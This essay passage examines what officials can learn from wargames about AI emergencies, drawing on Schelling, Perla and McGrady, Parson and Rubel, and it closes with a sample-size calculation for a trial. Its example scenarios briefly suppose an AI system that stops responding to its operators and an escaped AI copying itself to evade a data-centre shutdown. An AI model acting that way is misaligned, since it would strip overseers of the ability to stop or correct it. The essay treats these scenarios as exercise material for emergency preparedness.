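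Participants filled out a 12-item questionnaire about how much they felt they had learned and how engaging, challenging and believable they found the exercise. They rated the AI-generated attacks similarly to attacks written by people, so AEGIS seems to save experts a lot of time without making the exercise feel worse. The ratings don't show that anyone became better at catching intruders. In this field, researchers could test that fairly easily by planting a harmless intruder a month after the exercise and comparing how quickly trained and untrained teams found it.

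Models can also reduce the long waits for rulings that slowed the Newport games. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, reports that elaborate rules in teaching games can crowd out learning. In the 2026 academic year, a few of the college's seminars tried a simpler tabletop exercise and used language models to speed up adjudication. Panda and Reddie suggest models could also draft new events between rounds, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and look for patterns in hundreds of pages of debrief notes.

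*Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on plans for US Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Players would also get a review tool that includes a language model. Such a tool could reliably show a player when a ship ran out of fuel, but its explanation of what a real enemy would have done next would be much less certain.

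Officials preparing for an AI emergency could also benefit from games that are easy to repeat. An official might play 20 games in a month, each time practising how to order a data centre to shut down. The company might bargain in one game, stall in another and lie about its model in a third. After several games, the official should know whom to call, which legal power to use and what to ask the company's engineers. Organisers can check these answers against real procedures and laws. The varied opponents would also make it harder to rely on one plan.

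But players can learn a model's quirks just as thoroughly. Someone who played 20 games against the model playing Russia in the Arctic exercise might learn to expect a patient and predictable opponent, and be less prepared for a sudden threat than someone who had never played. Organisers can reduce this risk by changing the model, the prompt and the umpire between games. A lesson that holds across these changes is less likely to come from one model's habits, although every version of the game could still be wrong about how quickly a dangerous AI would spread.

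## What can be learned when no outcome arrives

Several people who spent years designing or studying games have argued that players can learn from them even if nobody finds out whether the ending was right. If so, an exercise about AGI could be worth playing today, although what players can learn depends on which of the arguments is correct.

### Surprises from other people

Thomas Schelling, a Nobel-winning economist who studied conflict and cooperation, wrote a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things that* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling says that games hold people's attention and let players try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, or make fun of their own government while playing a foreign leader. He thought analysts could in principle reach the same insights without a game, with one exception. Nobody,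 however clever, can list the things that would never occur to them, which Schelling called an impossibility theorem.

Suppose an official lists the ways an AI company might resist an order to hand over its best model, such as lawsuits, lobbying and delay. Then, in a wargame, the player running the company offers the model to an allied government instead. The official might not have thought of this even after another week with the list. It doesn't matter much whether a real company would do it, because the official can now ask a lawyer whether anything would prevent it.

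Schelling's argument shows that people need other people's ideas, but not necessarily a game. A colleague who read the official's list might have spotted the gap. A game, though, gives an opponent a stronger reason to look for gaps, and it lets players see how others interpret their actions. Schelling's example is the American blockade of Cuba in 1962, which he considered the best way for President Kennedy to convey his intentions to the Soviet leader. After a game, a player who moved ships as a warning can ask the other side whether they took it as one.

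### Experience through a story

In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), wargame designers Peter Perla and ED McGrady say they think games work because players live through a story. A novel's reader may feel afraid but doesn't have to do anything about it, whereas a player has to make a decision, defend it to the other people in the room and face the consequences. Perla and McGrady argue that this makes a game more like real experience than a book or film is, and that it prepares leaders even for crises that don't resemble the game in detail.

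Perla and McGrady offer little direct evidence for this. In one experiment they describe, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became the first US president or one written to create suspense about it. Those who read the suspenseful account took longer to confirm that he had been the first president. Perla and McGrady admit that this doesn't prove much. The experiment didn't involve a game, and hesitating over a known fact is very different from deciding well in a crisis.

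Their story about President Clinton is more persuasive. A novel, *The Cobra Event*, had made more of an impression on him than official briefings on biological terrorism, and he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. The White House also ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and after a special cabinet meeting that April, Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. He let a story direct his attention and then looked for evidence elsewhere, which seems a good way to use an exercise too. But the novel apparently did much to persuade him, so the episode doesn't show that he needed the game.

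People can also learn something false from a vivid experience. Dark Winter, a smallpox exercise in June 2001, assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others. Perla and McGrady think the exercise greatly exaggerated how fast smallpox spreads. Sam Nunn, the former senator who played the president, later described the players' shock and horror to Congress. Designers of other exercises applied some of the same assumptions to different diseases.

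Perla and McGrady also warn about what they call the sanitary fantasy, in which designers leave out things they can't bear to imagine. They doubt that anyone designing a game about the Iraq war would have included American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, though the abuse badly damaged America's reputation in the Arab world. Although an opponent can surprise a player, Schelling's theorem still applies to the group as a whole, since nobody in the game can supply an idea that would never occur to any of them.

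The psychologist Dietrich Dörner, whom Perla and McGrady draw on, thought people learn to handle complex problems by facing one situation after another and discussing their mistakes. Perla and McGrady accept that role-playing games are hard to record, vary and repeat. They would combine them with computer games, which people can replay, and board games, whose rules players can see and even change.

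### What Parson wanted from a game

Edward Parson, an environmental policy researcher then at Harvard, was more selective about what games are good for. *Parson* (2007), from A Horse of Peas, summarises a 1996 chapter in which he considered four uses. He thought complex games made poor experiments because researchers can't control or repeat them well enough. He also doubted that they were good for teaching decision makers what a problem is really like, because this works only if the designers know something true and important that the players don't, and that would change what the players do. He thought games had so far been most useful for helping people think of new ideas, and he saw some promise in using them to combine knowledge from different fields.

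Many AI exercises aim to show officials what an AI crisis would be like, but Parson's conditions make this use hard to justify. Designers may know more than officials about current AI systems, but neither group has seen such a crisis.

In July 1995, Parson tested a game with more modest aims. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) describes how 25 people, including officials, academics and people from industry, spent two days playing the leaders of the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. They negotiated over climate change at conferences set in 2005 and 2020, then spent a third morning criticising the exercise. Parson wanted to find options that people had overlooked and questions that needed research. He explicitly ruled out predicting the future, teaching negotiation and testing hypotheses as aims.

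His imaginary 2005 was partly right. It included a Kyoto Protocol from 1997, though diplomats had already scheduled the Kyoto conference when he wrote. It also had the American presidency changing hands in 1997 and again in 2005, when the winner had campaigned on the environment, but Bill Clinton and George W. Bush were both re-elected. Mistakes like these would spoil a forecast, but they wouldn't make any good idea a player had for checking countries' emissions less useful.

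Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, argues that computer models and expert panels leave some of policymakers' needs unmet, including knowing which questions to ask and how other powerful groups will react. For example, the US government can't work out the effect of stricter fuel standards without considering what carmakers would do. People who settle too early on one description of a problem risk "giving precise answers to the wrong questions". An official might arrive at an AI exercise wanting to know when a rival will build AGI, and leave wanting to know how long it takes to shut down a data centre. The new question is better partly because someone can measure the answer.

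### When to believe a game

Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, thought that games could produce real knowledge but also "valid-looking garbage". In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world well enough to help people solve problems. He calls most of what a game produces "indicative", meaning that it points to possible events and causes, and people still have to judge whether these apply to the real situation. The company's offer of its model to an ally is indicative in this sense, because the official has learned from it that the move is conceivable, but not that it is likely.

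Rubel wants analysts to trace each result back to the decisions and rulings that produced it. He imagines two games in which the same type of warship sinks several times. In one, the umpires are studying how well the ship can defend itself. In the other, they sink ships on purpose to see how officers report the losses. An analyst who only counted the sinkings would conclude from both games that the ship was weak, though only one had tested its defenses. Similarly, if a dangerous AI escapes in six of ten exercises, it matters how many of those times the facilitator needed it to escape.

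When umpires rule freely, they sometimes choose a result that suits the purpose of the game and then work out how the players' moves could have led to it. Rubel thinks people can still use such games to find flaws in a plan, but not to learn who would win. He gives even less weight to events that record only what people said. Insiders call these BOGSATs, short for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". By that standard, RAND's Day After exercises, with their fixed story, mostly record informed opinion.

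He also worries about organisations that ignore what a game did reveal. He calls unwelcome or subtle findings "whispers", and his example is the question about an American ambush that Japanese planners dismissed before Midway. A contractor hoping for more work has little reason to press such a finding on a client. Rubel recommends independent analysts, and wants them to give the results directly to the head of the organisation before staff edit them. An AI company that pays for its own exercise would have the same problem.

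### Checking the parts

Some knowledge from games needs much less caution. In one game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster. This was a legal requirement and didn't depend on the scenario. Rubel also points out that officers who send each other orders in a game are really communicating, even though the war is simulated. If an order reaches the wrong person, researchers can study that as they would any other experimental result, preferably over several runs.

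Organisers can partially validate an exercise that nobody can validate as a whole by checking the parts that already exist in the world and labelling the rest as assumptions. In an AI exercise, officials can check legal powers and chains of command, much as they could check the gaps that RAND's players found. Engineers can compare the computing capacity in the scenario with the number of chips a company has and the power those chips need. Researchers can put a current AI model in a situation from the scenario and record what it does, although a later model may behave differently.

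Even if every one of these parts is correct, the exercise can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose lawyers confirm that an emergency order takes two days, and engineers confirm that they can cut the power an hour after receiving it. The designer must still guess how long an escaped AI needs to copy itself elsewhere. Players will learn that the law is far too slow if the designer chooses six hours, and that it works well if the designer chooses two weeks. The checked parts are the same in both versions, so the guess alone determines the lesson. Those parts may also make the guess more convincing, because players who recognise their own laws and job titles have less reason to doubt the rest.

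Rubel describes a Naval War College game in 2000 in which officers had to act very quickly at the start of a war, with the help of an advanced computer network. A small group of experts played the national leaders, and the game's directors pressed them to decide fast. They did, so the officers struck first and won easily. The organisers concluded that faster command was very valuable. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the portrayal of the national leaders was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. The officers may have used the network as well as they seemed to, but real leaders might have kept them waiting.

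### Debriefs and disaster games

Facilitators often say that players learn most in the debrief, and there is good evidence that debriefs help. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75% of those who didn't. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur reviewed 61 studies in 2021 and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations. The later review built on the earlier one, so the two findings aren't independent.

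These are large effects, but Keiser and Arthur's average combines several kinds of training outcome, so it doesn't measure only performance on objectively scored tasks. A debrief can teach the most when someone can establish what went wrong. If a medical team gave a drug four minutes late, the instructor can show them the recording and ask why. After an AI exercise, a facilitator can do the same with an order that went to the wrong agency. But if the players trusted a rival state and it betrayed them, the group may spend half an hour treating a facilitator's ruling as the players' mistake. Parson wanted players to be free to criticise the game's design during the debrief, which would at least give them a chance to object.

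Games about natural hazards should be easier to evaluate than games about AI, because scientists know a good deal about floods and earthquakes. Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues, in *Gamified Disaster Education*, a 2026 review, nevertheless found little strong evidence. Of 132 publications, only 42 measured any effect on players. Of those 42:

- 34 tested players before and after the game
- 8 had a control group
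- 5 followed players up later
- 1 reported what people actually did afterwards

Most of the studies that tested knowledge found that it improved. But people may do better on a questionnaire because they have seen it before, and without a control group, researchers can't rule this out. None of the 132 publications had methods registered in advance, which would have made it harder to report only the favorable results.

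The comparisons with other kinds of teaching are more useful. In New Zealand, players became more confident that they could cope with a hazard, but so did people who had read a leaflet. In another experiment, people who played one of two games gained more knowledge than people who had conventional lessons, but those who did a practice drill gained most. Heidenreich and colleagues found only one study of behaviour, in which people who had played a game about local flooding went on to form a community flood partnership. That is encouraging, although people willing to play such a game may have been likely to organise anyway.

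Most of these games were digital, and many were for a single player, so they provide little evidence about exercises in which officials negotiate around a table. They still suggest comparing an AI exercise with a well-written briefing, and not only with doing nothing. The exercise may be better than nothing but no better than the briefing, which costs much less.

### What feedback each skill needs

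People practise several skills in an exercise at once, and these need different kinds of feedback.

| Skill | Feedback it needs | Can an exercise supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Following a procedure | Whether each step was correct and on time | Yes, if a correct procedure exists |
| Communicating | Whether the other person understood | Yes |
| Seeing another party's constraints | A response from someone who knows them | Only if the right person plays the role |
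| Generating options | Ideas the player missed, and whether they would work | The ideas, but often not whether they would work |
| Noticing missing information | What was missing and whether it mattered | Yes, for gaps the designer planted |
| Estimating probabilities | The outcomes of many real events | No, unless organisers add real questions |

Organisers can test communication without knowing anything about the future. After a player gives an order, organisers can ask the recipient to write down what it was, then compare that with what the player meant. If an official meant "stop training the model" and the company heard "stop selling it", the organisers have found a real misunderstanding.

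Another party's constraints are harder to learn from an exercise, because a confident player can invent them. A former company lawyer can explain that the directors must vote before the company hands over a model. A student in the same role might agree at once, and an official negotiating with them would leave with a false idea of how easy such negotiations are. Organisers can reduce the risk by having someone who has done the job check the role description.

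Players could practise noticing missing information with a report that an AI system has stopped responding to its operators. The designer leaves out whether anyone else has a copy of the system. If a player orders a shutdown without asking about copies, the designer can point this out afterwards without knowing how the crisis would have ended. But players practise only with gaps the designer thought of, and the most important gap in a real crisis may be a different one.

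Learning to estimate probabilities takes the most feedback. A player who gives an AI accident a 30% chance learns nothing about that estimate when the facilitator announces an accident. Organisers could add forecasting questions about real events and send players their Brier scores, but people can practise that way just as well without an exercise.

### An illustrative trial

Researchers could test whether exercises teach these skills without waiting for an AI crisis. The following design is an invented illustration.

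The researchers recruit 200 officials who have never taken part in an AI exercise. They randomly assign half of them to play a four-hour exercise with a debrief. The others spend four hours reading the same briefing and writing a plan. Because both groups get the same facts and the same amount of time, any difference between them should come from playing.

A month later, each official works alone on two new scenarios and writes a short memo on what to do. Two judges score each memo without knowing which group the official was in. They use a marking scheme, written before the trial, that sticks as far as possible to questions with right answers, such as whether the official named the correct legal power and asked for the information that the designers had left out. If the judges instead marked how wise the AI policy seemed, players might score well just for adopting the experts' opinions.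 One of the scenarios could be a little-known past crisis with the names changed, as in Green's experiments.

The officials also give probabilities for 30 real events that will be settled within a year. Some of these should resemble events in the exercise. If the players give those higher probabilities than the readers do, the researchers will know within a day that playing changed people's expectations. They will need the outcomes to learn whether the change was an improvement.

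Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect an improvement of 0.4 standard deviations in the memo scores. With an effect of that size, the average player would outscore about 66% of the readers. The usual formula for the number of people needed is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.4² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). About 100 people per group would be enough. With only 20 per group, the chance would fall to about a quarter, so a trial that found nothing would be very weak evidence that exercises don't work. Detecting a smaller effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take 392 people per group, and the benefit for forecasting could easily be that small.

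The formula also assumes that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. Ten people who play together share a facilitator and a story, so their scores will probably be somewhat alike. If 5% of the variation in players' scores comes from which session they attended, the researchers should multiply the number of players by 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45. They would then need about 145 players, in 15 sessions, as well as the 100 readers. RAND has run more than three times as many Day After sessions, so an organisation that regularly holds such exercises could easily run a trial of this size.
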